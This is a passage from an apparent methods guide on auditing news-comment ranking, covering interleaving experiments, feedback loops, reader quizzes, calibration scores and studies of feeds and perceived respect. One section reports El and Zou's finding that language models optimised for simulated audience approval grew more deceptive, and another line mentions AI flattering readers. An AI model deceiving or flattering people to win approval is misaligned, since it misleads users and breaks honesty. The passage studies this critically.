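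### UniCoRn and its tie-breaks

*A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) extended interleaving to groups of any size with a method called UniCoRn ("unifying counterfactual rankings"). When two items are due the same position, UniCoRn orders them at random. It also has a setting for balancing accuracy against the amount of computation.

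That setting matters a great deal for an experiment on incentives. Suppose the old rule ranks eight comments from 1 to 8 and the new rule ranks them in reverse. Comments 1 to 4 are assigned to the old rule and 5 to 8 to the new one. The most accurate version of UniCoRn gives the order 8, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 if the new rule's comments win every toss. The version that needs the least computation leaves the old rule's comments in place and re-sorts only the others among their existing positions, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 6, 5. Comment 8 then comes fifth, even though the new rule ranks it first and its author wrote exactly what that rule rewards.

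Two rules are rarely exact opposites, so the problem would usually be milder. But when Nandy and colleagues used UniCoRn at LinkedIn, they chose the version that needed the least computation, to avoid slowing the service down.

Wang and Ba, who also work at LinkedIn, found that the coin tosses themselves cause bias. They propose two principles:

- Consistency: the comment that the old rule ranks first and the comment that the new rule ranks first must have the same chance of ending up in each position on the page. The same goes for the comments the rules rank second, third and so on.
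- Monotonicity: a comment that its own rule ranks higher must get at least as much attention, on average, as one that the rule ranks lower.

In their example, four items are worth 0.9, 1, 1 and 0.9 to readers, who look only at the top two positions. The old rule puts the first two items on top, for a total of 1.9. The new rule puts the middle two on top, for a total of 2.0, so it is better. They then simulated an experiment with half the items under each rule:

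| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| True value if the site used only this rule | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Estimate from UniCoRn with coin tosses | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| Estimate with Wang and Ba's tie-breaks | 1.90 | 1.97 |

Settling ties by coin toss often puts the wrong item on top. In the corrected method, the site settles a tie by checking where each item stands in the other rule's ranking. If that rule would move one item down and the other up, the one that would move down goes on top. Otherwise the site picks at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the groups. When LinkedIn switched to this method, Wang and Ba found that the earlier one had put about 85% of creators in the wrong position, typically by two or three places.

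### Feedback loops and copying

Even when the page is merged correctly, the experiment can give a misleading result if a comment's position depends on what happened earlier. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, tested a change to Tencent's advertising system. The system raises or lowers an advert's score during the day to correct earlier errors in predicting its results, and the new version made smaller corrections. The new version had consistently done better in simulations, but the interleaved experiment, with 10% of adverts in each group, suggested that it cut advertising spending by 23%, views by 27% and the value of goods sold by 21%.

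Zhu and colleagues blame a feedback loop. Adverts under the new version kept higher scores early in the day, so they built up a worse record of overestimates. The system then ranked them lower because of that record. They would not have fallen in this way if every advert had been under the new version.

A news site would have a similar loop if it limited how often one person could appear in the top three. Commenters who did well under the new ranking rule on Monday would be gone from the top three by Thursday, so the ranking rule would seem to offer little reward.

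To detect such loops, Zhu and colleagues suggest ranking both groups by the same rule and checking whether their average positions diverge. In an experiment on content, however, the positions should also diverge if commenters under the new rule have learnt to write for it, so the site needs to compare only the part of the score that depends on history, such as the penalty for recent appearances.

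People also copy one another. If commenters under the old rule see well-sourced comments at the top of the page, some will start to cite sources too. Suppose the new ranking improves comments by 4 points, but the comparison group gains half of that by imitation. The measured gain will be 2 points.

This is a good reason to reconsider double randomisation. If the site puts each person in the same half as a reader and as a writer, they will mostly see comments by people under their own rule and have little chance to copy the others. The missing comments also matter less than in a small market. An article with 3,000 comments still has about 1,500 in each half, which is plenty to fill a page, although people couldn't reply to anyone in the other half.

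### What commenters need before they can respond

All these designs can place a comment correctly without anybody changing how they write. Producers have to notice the rule before they can adapt to it. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews research on how creators respond to recommendation algorithms. Some creators conclude from experience that the algorithm favours provocative content, and they adjust what they make to fit that belief, which may be wrong.

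Interleaving makes it especially hard for commenters to learn what the new rule rewards. If only 1% of them are under it, nearly everything at the top of the page is there because of the old rule. Anyone who studies the page will learn the old rule, and only the ranking of their own comments could suggest otherwise. The site should ask both groups what they think the ranking rewards. If their answers are the same, the experiment hasn't tested the incentive yet.

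*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a double-randomised experiment on a large short-video platform, which paired 3% of creators with 3% of users in each group for three weeks. The rule being tested showed new videos to more users in groups that existing content served badly. Compared with the control group, the number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second and 0.48% higher in the third. The paper suggests that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

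Likes per view rose by 1.13%, which the paper takes as a sign that creators were making videos better suited to those groups. But the new rule also changed which videos people saw, so better selection could explain the rise.

Finally, somebody has to judge the content by a measure the ranking doesn't use, and field experiments rarely do this. They mostly count how much people produce:

- At Facebook, *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports that a random 2% of producers got extra distribution to their followers. They received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more.
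- On Reddit, Srinivasan (2023) added AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts and found that the attention led people to post more.
- At LinkedIn, Nandy and colleagues counted visits. The members whom a new ranking model recommended to others made 0.11% more of them.
- *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), which also paired creators with users, took the number of creators active each day as its core measure for creators.

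Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, come closer to measuring quality. A short-video platform in Asia boosted a random half of 960,401 small creators for two weeks in 2022. The boosted creators got 266% more exposure and made 5.87% more videos, and Hu and colleagues conclude that quality did not suffer. But they measured quality by the shares of viewers who liked, commented on or forwarded a video, which reflect viewers' reactions rather than whether the video was good. They could calculate these shares only for the 19% of creators who posted during the experiment. If the boost kept some creators posting who would otherwise have stopped, the active creators in the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

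Most of these experiments also changed how much attention producers got, not what they had to do to earn it. Experiments that change the ranking criterion and then ask independent raters about the content are much harder to find. A news site that already has a panel could run one fairly easily, because the panel can compare the two groups' content just as it compares content from two months.

### Rolling out by region or language

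A publisher with, say, ten local papers could avoid shared pages by drawing lots to choose five that get the new ranking in January, with the other five getting it in July. All the producers on a paper's site are then under the same rule, so they can notice it, discuss it and copy one another as they would after a full launch.

The auditor compares how much each group of papers changed, using random samples of all their comments. Suppose the panel's average rises from 40 to 46 at the papers that switched in January, and from 41 to 44 at those still waiting. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. If the second group also improves after it switches in July, the first result is less likely to be a coincidence.

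The main weakness is the small number of newspapers. Wang and Ba make the same point about experiments that assign whole clusters of people to a rule. Comments at one newspaper resemble one another because many concern the same local disputes or come from the same few prolific commenters. If the auditor rates 200 comments from each of the ten newspapers, and differences between newspapers account for 2% of the variation in ratings, the correction for clustering is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 2,000 comments then carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

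An experiment with very few papers can't give a convincing result. With four papers, there are only six ways to choose which two go first, so even if the ranking had no effect, those two would show the two largest gains one time in six. With ten papers, there are 252 ways to choose which five go first, so the first five would show the five largest gains by chance only one time in 252.

Rolling out the ranking by language separates commenters better than rolling it out by region, since few people comment in more than one language. But the same raters usually can't judge every language, and the classifier may be less accurate in some, so the same ranking would reward commenters differently. If the regions share a language, the panel can rate everything in one mixed batch, but people read and comment across regional boundaries, which spreads the effect to papers that don't have the ranking yet.

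### Telling some commenters what counts

A site could instead keep one ranking for everybody and tell only a randomly chosen group of producers the criterion. This is a proposal rather than an established method. It directly addresses the problem that producers may not notice a rule, and the site doesn't have to merge two rankings.

The site would divide its regular commenters into three groups. The first would get no message. The second would be told that the ranking is meant to reward comments that give specific reasons. The third would be told about a cue that the classifier happens to reward, such as acknowledging other views. After three months, the auditor would compare the groups on both the classifier's score and the panel's ratings.

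Earlier, the classifier gave 15 points either for a real reason or for courtesy phrases, while the panel gave 10 for the reason and 2 for the phrases. Suppose 40% of the people in each informed group act on their message:

| Message | What people add | Gain on the classifier | Gain with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Real reasons | 6 | 4 |
| The aim | Courtesy phrases | 6 | 0.8 |
| The cue | Courtesy phrases | 6 | 0.8 |

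If the results match the first and third rows, the site can safely publish its aim but should be careful about publishing details of the classifier. If they match the second and third rows, even a general description encourages mimicry.

Competition for the top three positions matters less here, because the auditor compares what people wrote rather than where it appeared. People may still pass the tip on, which would make the groups more alike. The experiment is also unfair to those who don't receive the message, so it should be short, and the site should tell everybody the aim when it ends.

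People might also follow advice simply because somebody gave it to them. To test this, the site could send the same messages to people whose page it sorts by date, where good comments earn no better position. Any improvement there would come from the advice rather than the reward. Two experiments give some idea of what to expect from a reward alone and from advice alone.

### A reward without advice: the student ranking competitions

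Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, ran competitions in which students, who could earn bonus marks, wrote short documents to rank highly for a search query. Each of the 15 queries had five competing documents, two from these students and three from an earlier competition. The students didn't know the ranking formula, but after each round they could see the ranking and read all five documents.

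From the second round, a simple program competed too. It replaced one sentence in one of those three documents with a sentence from a higher-ranked document, choosing the swap that seemed most likely to improve the document's ranking while still fitting the surrounding text. Five crowd workers, whose judgements did not affect the ranking, then assessed each document. A document counted as high quality, or as relevant to the query, if at least three of them judged it so.

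| | Average rank, round 1 → 2 (1 is best) | High quality | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.20 → 3.40 | 87% → 90% | 93% → 87% |
| Program | 3.13 → 2.67 | 100% → 93% | 87% → 87% |
| Program's document, left unedited | 3.13 → 3.40 | 100% → 100% | 87% → 87% |

The program started at 100% because Goren and Tennenholtz gave it only high-quality documents. Its drop to 93% amounts to one document, since the test had 15 queries. A larger test on 31 queries from the earlier competition found no significant difference in quality between the program's edits and students' edits of the same documents. On this evidence, one round of adaptation did little harm.

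The quality of the program's documents fell in every round, partly because the program sometimes inserted a sentence that the document already contained, which raters disliked. The quality of the students' documents also fell after the second round, though less steeply. Goren and Tennenholtz had designed the program for a single edit, so its decline is not surprising, but an auditor who checked only once would have missed it.

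The last row of the table also shows interference. The unedited document's position worsened from 3.13 to 3.40 because its rivals had changed. A commenter whose position gets worse may therefore be writing as well as before.

All the students were under one ranking formula, so the competitions can't show what they would have written under a different one. The only hint comes from the earlier competition, where low quality had brought heavy ranking penalties. The share of its documents that were high quality rose from 40% to 77% between the first two rounds. But those documents came from different students, and they had more room to improve because they started much lower, partly because the program had taken a high-quality document from each set.

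### Advice without a reward: the curiosity experiment

In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,282 American adults, who believed they were trying a new social media app. Participants spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate with six accounts that were really AI bots. They used one of three versions of the app, none of which ranked posts higher for being curious. The control group's version looked like an ordinary app. The second group's version was called Curio and came with instructions to "spark curiosity" and ask questions. The third group had the same instructions, a text box with the prompt "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button instead of "Like".

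Jigsaw's software scored the text for curiosity, from 0 to 1:

| | Control | Instructions | Instructions and new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a question mark | 52% | 74.7% | 79% |
| Average curiosity score of posts | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Comments with a question mark | 9.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Average curiosity score of comments | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

So a few lines of instructions raised the scores of people's posts considerably, even without any ranking. Because the software is sensitive to punctuation, Neubrander and colleagues also adjusted for the number of question marks, and the posts still scored higher. The posts also scored slightly lower for toxicity on the same software.

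Participants also rated their own intellectual humility before and after, for example whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence. These ratings hardly changed, and the changes did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence of mimicry, because a lasting trait is unlikely to change in 15 minutes, and people can ask a sincere question without becoming humbler. Having human raters judge whether the writers seemed to want answers to their questions would have been more informative.

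Comments, where participants responded to someone else, made up more than three-quarters of what they wrote, but neither measure of curiosity changed significantly there. Neubrander and colleagues suggest that people may use comments to answer questions rather than ask them, or that the session was too short for the habit to spread to comments. A platform that scored only posts would have reported a large rise in curiosity, even though most of what participants wrote showed no significant change.

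## Measuring what readers gain: accurate beliefs and feeling respected

So far the auditor has measured comments and the people who write them. But the news site ranks comments for the sake of its readers, so the auditor has to measure readers too, to find out whether they gain anything. Even if the panel is right that the comments now give more reasons, readers may know no more about Mill Street in June than they did in January. They may skip the longer comments or already know the reasons in them.

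### Why approval, clicks and votes are not enough

Approval is the easiest reader measure to collect, through likes, clicks, purchases or votes. But people often approve of things that mislead them, and producers who compete for approval can gradually start misleading people without anybody intending it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. They instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models wrote two versions of each. An old GPT model then played an audience of 20 characters, who gave their thoughts on both versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most of the audience picked. In a second method, which the table below covers, they also trained the models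 to predict the audience's thoughts.

The audience saw only the messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them, so it couldn't catch invented details. Another GPT model compared each message with its source and flagged deceptive ones.

| Task | Model | How often the audience preferred the trained version | Deceptive messages, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
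| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The audience preferred the trained version in all six cases, though only barely in the first. Deception rose in five of them. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation. Someone who saw only the audience's choices couldn't have told that case from the other five.

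The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% boost in engagement. Those figures are Qwen's results on social media, where deceptive posts rose from about 17 in every 1,000 to 48. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but in both pairs the gain comes from one trained model and the harm from another. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deception.

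A more serious limit is that El and Zou simulated the audiences. They checked one case with real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), about as often as the simulated customers had. They didn't check the results with real voters or social media users. The people in the product check said only which description would make them more likely to buy, so this was another measure of approval. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product listing never mentioned it. A shopper could prefer that description because of the false detail, much as the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers that sounded right.

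### Building a quiz about Mill Street

To measure what readers believe, the auditor recruits people who haven't followed the dispute and randomly assigns each of them to see the top comments from either January or June. The auditor uses the new ranking for both months so that only the comments differ. Everyone then takes the same quiz.

If the auditor writes the questions after reading the June comments, the June group will do better simply because the answers were on its page. It is safer to start with a list of what a resident needs to know to make up their mind about the closure, drawn from the council's papers and a reporter's phone calls. The auditor can add some rumours that commenters have spread, as long as equal numbers come from each month.

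Each item then gets a true version and a false one, such as "The nearest car park is half a mile from Mill Street" and "The nearest car park is 100 yards from Mill Street". Each reader sees one of the two at random. Because the true and false statements cover the same facts in the same style, nobody can do well just by noticing that the false ones sound odd. The list should also include items on which most people would otherwise be guessing, because a quiz on which everybody already scores 95% has little room to show an improvement.

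### Discernment, sensitivity and the Brier score

The false statements are there to catch readers who have simply become more trusting. Researchers who study misinformation often summarise such a quiz by its discernment score:

discernment = average belief in true statements − average belief in false statements.

Suppose the results for Mill Street are these:

| | After the January comments | After the June comments |
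|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 60% | 70% |
| False statements accepted | 30% | 40% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points |

The June readers are no better at telling true statements from false ones. They accept more of both, perhaps because the comments sound so reasonable. A quiz made up only of true statements would have shown a gain of 10 points.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates that ability from a general readiness to say "true". It assumes that statements vary in how plausible they seem, with one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones, and that a reader accepts whatever passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

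d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of true statements that readers accept, F is the share of false ones, and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold is

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

In the example, d′ is 0.78 in both January (0.253 + 0.524) and June (0.524 + 0.253), and only the threshold has changed, from 0.14 to −0.14.

Two groups of readers can have the same discernment but different d′. Readers who accept 95% of true statements and 65% of false ones also have a discernment of 30 points, but their d′ is 1.26, because near the ends of the scale it takes a larger change in plausibility to move the percentage by the same amount. Discernment is easier to explain, but d′ is fairer when one group is much more trusting than the other, provided that the bell curves are roughly right. The auditor should choose between them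 before seeing the results.

True-or-false answers also hide how sure people are. The auditor can instead ask readers for the probability that each statement is true, and calculate the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the reader's probability and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

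Suppose readers answer correctly on 70% of the statements in both months. In January they are 70% sure of each answer, which matches their accuracy, and their Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The June comments leave them 95% sure but no more often right, and their score worsens to 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

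If the readers are equally good at judging true and false statements, their average belief in true statements rises from 58% to 68% and their average belief in false ones falls from 42% to 32%. Discernment, the gap between the two averages, therefore more than doubles, from 16 points to 36, so an auditor who reported only discernment would mistake the readers' overconfidence for learning.

### Asking later and in other words

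One of the Mill Street comments gives the council's figure of 300 vans a week. A minute after reading it, people could agree that "the council's survey counts 300 vans a week" just by recognising the words. A better test statement is "More than 100 vans a day use Mill Street." Readers have to do some arithmetic to see that this is false, since 300 a week averages only 60 a day even if no vans come at weekends. The best questions draw on several comments or articles, so that no commenter can supply the answer in one line.

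The auditor should also test people a week or two later, when they have forgotten most of the wording. Taking a quiz helps people remember the material, so the auditor should quiz half of the readers immediately and the other half only after the delay. If the June group leads by 12 points immediately but by only 2 a fortnight later, readers have kept very little of that advantage. The delayed quiz can also reveal harm, such as when people remember a striking number but forget that its source looked doubtful. Some people won't come back, so the auditor has to check that similar numbers drop out of both groups.

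A good quiz may still find nothing, as happened when the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested its participants' knowledge of the news.

### The feed people liked best left them least accurate

Questions about the future are useful to an auditor because nobody can leak the answers. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) used three such questions to compare feeds in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They published a longer version under the same title in 2026.

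First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts, six for and six against each of six claims. Three of the claims were forecasts about July 2023: that US share prices would end the month lower than they had ended January, that it would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month. The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. People had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that agreed with their existing beliefs and a 24% chance of upvoting one that didn't.

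Then 995 other people rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated it again. Burton and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five feeds:

- random posts;
- posts with the most votes, up or down (engagement);
- posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side (personalised engagement), which is closest to ordinary social media;
- posts with the most even split of upvotes between liberals and conservatives (bridging);
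- posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had passed over, which might contain inconvenient facts (intelligence-based ranking, an attempt to make beliefs more accurate).

To score the forecasts, they used the Brier score on a scale of 0 to 100. If T is 100 when the forecast came true and 0 when it didn't, Bᵢ is one person's belief and B̄ is the group's average belief, then

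collective error = (T − B̄)²,

average individual error = average of (Bᵢ − T)².

By these definitions, the average individual error equals the collective error plus the variance of people's beliefs. The average individual error can therefore fall just because people's beliefs move closer together. Suppose two readers put the chance of a record July at 40% and 80%, and July does set a record. Their average individual error is (60² + 20²)/2 = 2,000. If they both move to 60%, it drops to 1,600, although their average belief hasn't changed. An auditor who wants to know whether a group has learnt anything needs to measure both individual and collective error.

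The table shows how often a random group of 100 people with the intelligence-based feed had a better change in accuracy than a random group with another feed:

| Compared with | Collective accuracy | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement, not personalised | 17% | 25% |

On the matters of opinion, bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement 65% of the time, but it beat each of the other three feeds only 33% to 38% of the time.

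The personalised engagement feed did worst on consensus and on both kinds of accuracy. Yet the people who used it gave the posts they saw the most upvotes and the highest ratings for insight. People found the ordinary engagement feed's posts the least civil and the most emotional, but that feed easily beat the one designed for accuracy. If a site had chosen among these feeds by asking readers how insightful the posts were, it would have chosen the one that left them least accurate.

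The exact order of the feeds may not mean much. With only three forecasts and three posts about each, a feed could win by happening to push people towards what later occurred. For example, if its posts raised the average belief in a record July from 60 to 70, the collective error fell from 1,600 to 900. Had July been cooler, the same posts would have raised the error from 3,600 to 4,900. Burton and colleagues also drew their groups of 100 repeatedly from the same 200 or so people per feed, so the percentages don't show how likely a new experiment is to give the same result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, with which all three researchers are affiliated, called the effects highly topic-specific in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

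### Accuracy about what other people think

Readers also form beliefs about one another, and those can be just as wrong. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives the example of college students who overestimate how acceptable other students find binge drinking, and who drink more as a result even though they are uncomfortable with it themselves.

For Mill Street, the auditor could ask supporters of the closure what share of its opponents want better bus services, and then ask the opponents whether they do. If supporters guess 20% and the true figure is 55%, their error is −35 points. The sign is worth keeping, because an average of absolute errors wouldn't show whether people think too badly or too well of the other side.

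In *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in the Bluesky field experiment mentioned earlier. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One sorted posts by date and another by predicted engagement. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

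Every week, participants rated how appropriate other people on Bluesky thought it was to post toxic political content, from −50 to 50. They also rated how appropriate they themselves thought it was. Then

norm error = what a participant thinks others feel − the average of what participants say they feel.

A reviewer of the original plan had pressed for the second question. Suppose people with the engagement feed estimate the acceptability of such posts at 70 out of 100, and the control group estimates it at 60. If the true figure is 85, the engagement feed has brought people closer to the truth, though the difference between the groups could look like a distortion. A feed might also change the true figure by making people more tolerant of toxicity, so Brady and colleagues had to keep measuring both the perceived and the true figures.

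According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election than people with the date-ordered feed. They came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party. They also judged less accurately how much other people tolerated toxic posts. Although they saw more of these posts, they underestimated that tolerance. Brady suggests this is because toxic posts often draw many objections.

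Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. But it also says that the researchers hadn't expected the direction of the error. That fits the Kellogg account better, because Brady had earlier argued that feeds like this could make others seem more accepting of extreme views. If the Kellogg account is right, an auditor who asked readers only whether others found toxicity unacceptable would have recorded an improvement.

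Compared with the engagement feed, the diversified feed gave people a more accurate idea of how appropriate others found toxic posts, and they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. It did not significantly improve their estimates of how common divisive, moralising and emotional posts were. A redesigned feed can also overcorrect. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with simulated feeds and 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post such content, while a bridging algorithm made them underestimate how normal it was to post some kinds.

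The Bluesky experiment also shows how a score for the text can mislead. The diversified feed was meant to promote constructive posts, but it showed people fewer of them than the engagement feed did. About 10% of the posts the software classified as constructive also counted as moral outrage, and engagement ranking favoured those posts. When Brady and colleagues excluded them, the difference shrank considerably. Someone who judged the feeds by their share of constructive posts would have preferred the engagement feed, which gave people a less accurate picture of each other.

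The feeds did not significantly change participants' behaviour, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect on it. People so rarely liked, shared or wrote posts of these kinds that, for most kinds, the data could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% or rises of more than about 100% to 175%.

### Asking readers whether they would be respected

An auditor has to ask people whether a comment section is respectful, because council records can't show it. Saltz and colleagues asked readers two questions. First, they asked readers to imagine leaving a comment and say how confident they were that other commenters "would treat you with respect", with four answers from "not at all confident" to "very confident". They also asked how likely a new commenter was to get hostile replies, with five answers.

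The 460 participants were American news readers. Each saw ten comments on a political op-ed and ten on a list of New York's best restaurants, and had a minute or two for each page. One group saw comments in the newspaper's own order. For the other three groups, Jigsaw's classifiers chose the ten comments with the highest scores for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

These are the averages for the op-ed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the newspaper's order.

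| | Newspaper's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.07* | 2.04 |
| Hostile replies likely (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.16* | 4.13* |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.65* | 2.69* |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.33* | 2.35* |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.59* | 2.63* |
| Commenters favourable to Republicans (1–5) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.62* |

None of the rankings significantly changed how favourable the commenters seemed towards Democrats, or whether readers would look at the comments on a similar article in future. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to any outcome for the op-ed. On the restaurant article, ranking by constructiveness and ranking by personal stories each made the comments seem more informative, raising the average from 2.98 to about 3.3, but neither significantly improved any other outcome, including expected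 respect. Some readers disliked how long the constructive comments were, and one found it "a little exhausting to read it all".

According to the paper's title, both constructiveness and curiosity increase perceived respect. On the respect question, curiosity's effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038) and constructiveness's was not (p = 0.08). But their gains were almost identical, at 0.31 and 0.28 points, so there is no good reason to think that only one works. The drop in expected hostility makes a real effect more likely. Still, with eight outcomes, a single p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence, and even the higher averages are close to 2, which means "not very confident".

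Saltz and colleagues also left replies off the page, where a new commenter would find out how others treat them. And nobody had written these comments to score well with the classifier, so we can't tell from this result whether readers would feel as welcome among comments that were written that way.

A news site can compare readers' expectations with what happens. Suppose 70% of readers think a new commenter would get a hostile reply, but only 15% of new commenters get one. Readers are then too pessimistic, and a more favourable answer in June would mean their beliefs had become more accurate as well as more comfortable. If most new commenters do get hostile replies, readers who became more confident would be mistaken, and many who commented would get a hostile reply they didn't expect.

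### When politeness is enough to raise the score

One of the Mill Street commenters added, "Great discussion, and I respect everyone's point of view." A line like that probably makes a comment section feel more welcoming, and it takes far less effort than finding out what the other side thinks. An AI system could go further and flatter each person it replies to. Feeling respected is a real outcome for readers, but producers can target it directly, more easily than they can give people accurate beliefs about delivery vans.

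The auditor can measure the problem by showing some readers a page of comments with the courtesies and other readers the same page without them. If the courtesies alone raise confidence in respectful treatment from 1.8 to 2.1, they might explain all of a 0.3 rise between January and June.

It also helps to ask the people with whom the comment disagrees. A supporter of the writer's position may find "there are valid arguments on both sides" gracious. Someone on the other side, whose arguments the comment never mentions, may find it empty or even patronising. The auditor could ask them whether the comment describes their view in a way they would accept. Suppose readers rate three versions of a comment for respect, out of 10:

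| Version | Readers who agree with the comment | Readers who disagree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 6 | 4 |
| With courtesy phrases | 8 | 4.5 |
| With a fair summary of the other side's case | 7 | 7 |

If 80% of the site's readers agree with the comment, the courteous version gets the highest average, 7.3 against 7.0 for the fair summary, even though it does almost nothing to make the readers who disagree feel respected. The auditor should record each reader's position before they see any comments, since a persuasive comment might change it.

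Readers' behaviour is a further check, because people who feel respected may write better replies. Naab, Ruess and Küchler (2023), in *The influence of the deliberative quality of user comments*, studied 5,379 comments under German news outlets' Facebook posts. Among other things, they looked at whether a comment was respectful (free of insults and other incivility), rational (backed by reasons or evidence) and constructive (on topic, perhaps with a proposed solution or a genuine question). When a top-level comment had one of these qualities, its replies were more likely to have it too. Rational comments also got more replies.

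This was not an experiment, so careful articles may have attracted careful people, who wrote both the comments and the replies. But Naab and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had seen thoughtful comments wrote longer, more focused replies and spent more time on them than people who had seen less thoughtful ones.

One possible explanation is that people take the first comment as a sign of what is normal there. In that case, people will copy courtesy phrases too, and the replies will sound nicer without being any better. So the auditor should have raters ignore a reply's tone and check whether it answers a specific point in the comment. Counting replies isn't enough, because insults can also attract many replies.

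The auditor also needs both the share of replies that answer a comment's argument and the number of such replies per 1,000 people who saw the comment, because the share leaves out people who don't reply. Suppose 1,000 opponents of the closure see a comment in January, 20 of them reply, and 10 answer its argument. In June, another 1,000 see a comment, 40 reply, and 12 answer its argument. The share of replies that answer the argument has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number of opponents who answered it has risen from 10 to 12.

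Finally, courtesy phrases may lose their effect with repetition. The first "Great discussion" of the week may sound kind, but by the thirtieth, readers may take it for a formula and stop believing the people who mean it. A study in which everyone sees one page of ten comments can't detect this, so the auditor should bring the same readers back for several sessions and ask about respect each time. Suppose the comments with courtesy phrases start 0.3 points ahead of plain ones and end up level with them, while those that summarise the other side fairly keep their lead. The auditor can then be more confident that the fair summaries are what makes readers feel respected.

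## Running experiments on readers for long enough

Some effects on readers build up over weeks or months, too slowly for a quiz after one page of comments to detect. For instance, readers may come to think better of people on the other side. To measure such effects, the auditor has to control, for a long time, what readers see and survey them more than once. Experiments like this are expensive, their effects are usually small, and few capture how producers adapt.

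### Decisions to make before recruiting anyone

A platform can change the ranking for a random group of its users, on phones as well as computers, without asking them to install anything. Outside researchers need the platform's cooperation to do the same. Meta cooperated with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

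Without such an agreement, researchers can use a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends and rearranges them before they appear. The extension misses everything people read on their phones. It also slows the page down a little, so the control group needs the same delay.

The auditor must then decide how long to run the experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that industry experiments typically last between three days and three months, and that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially at that rate, an experiment would show only 15% of it after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three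 months. Readers' beliefs and feelings may change at a different pace, but a two-week experiment could easily miss most of a change in them too.

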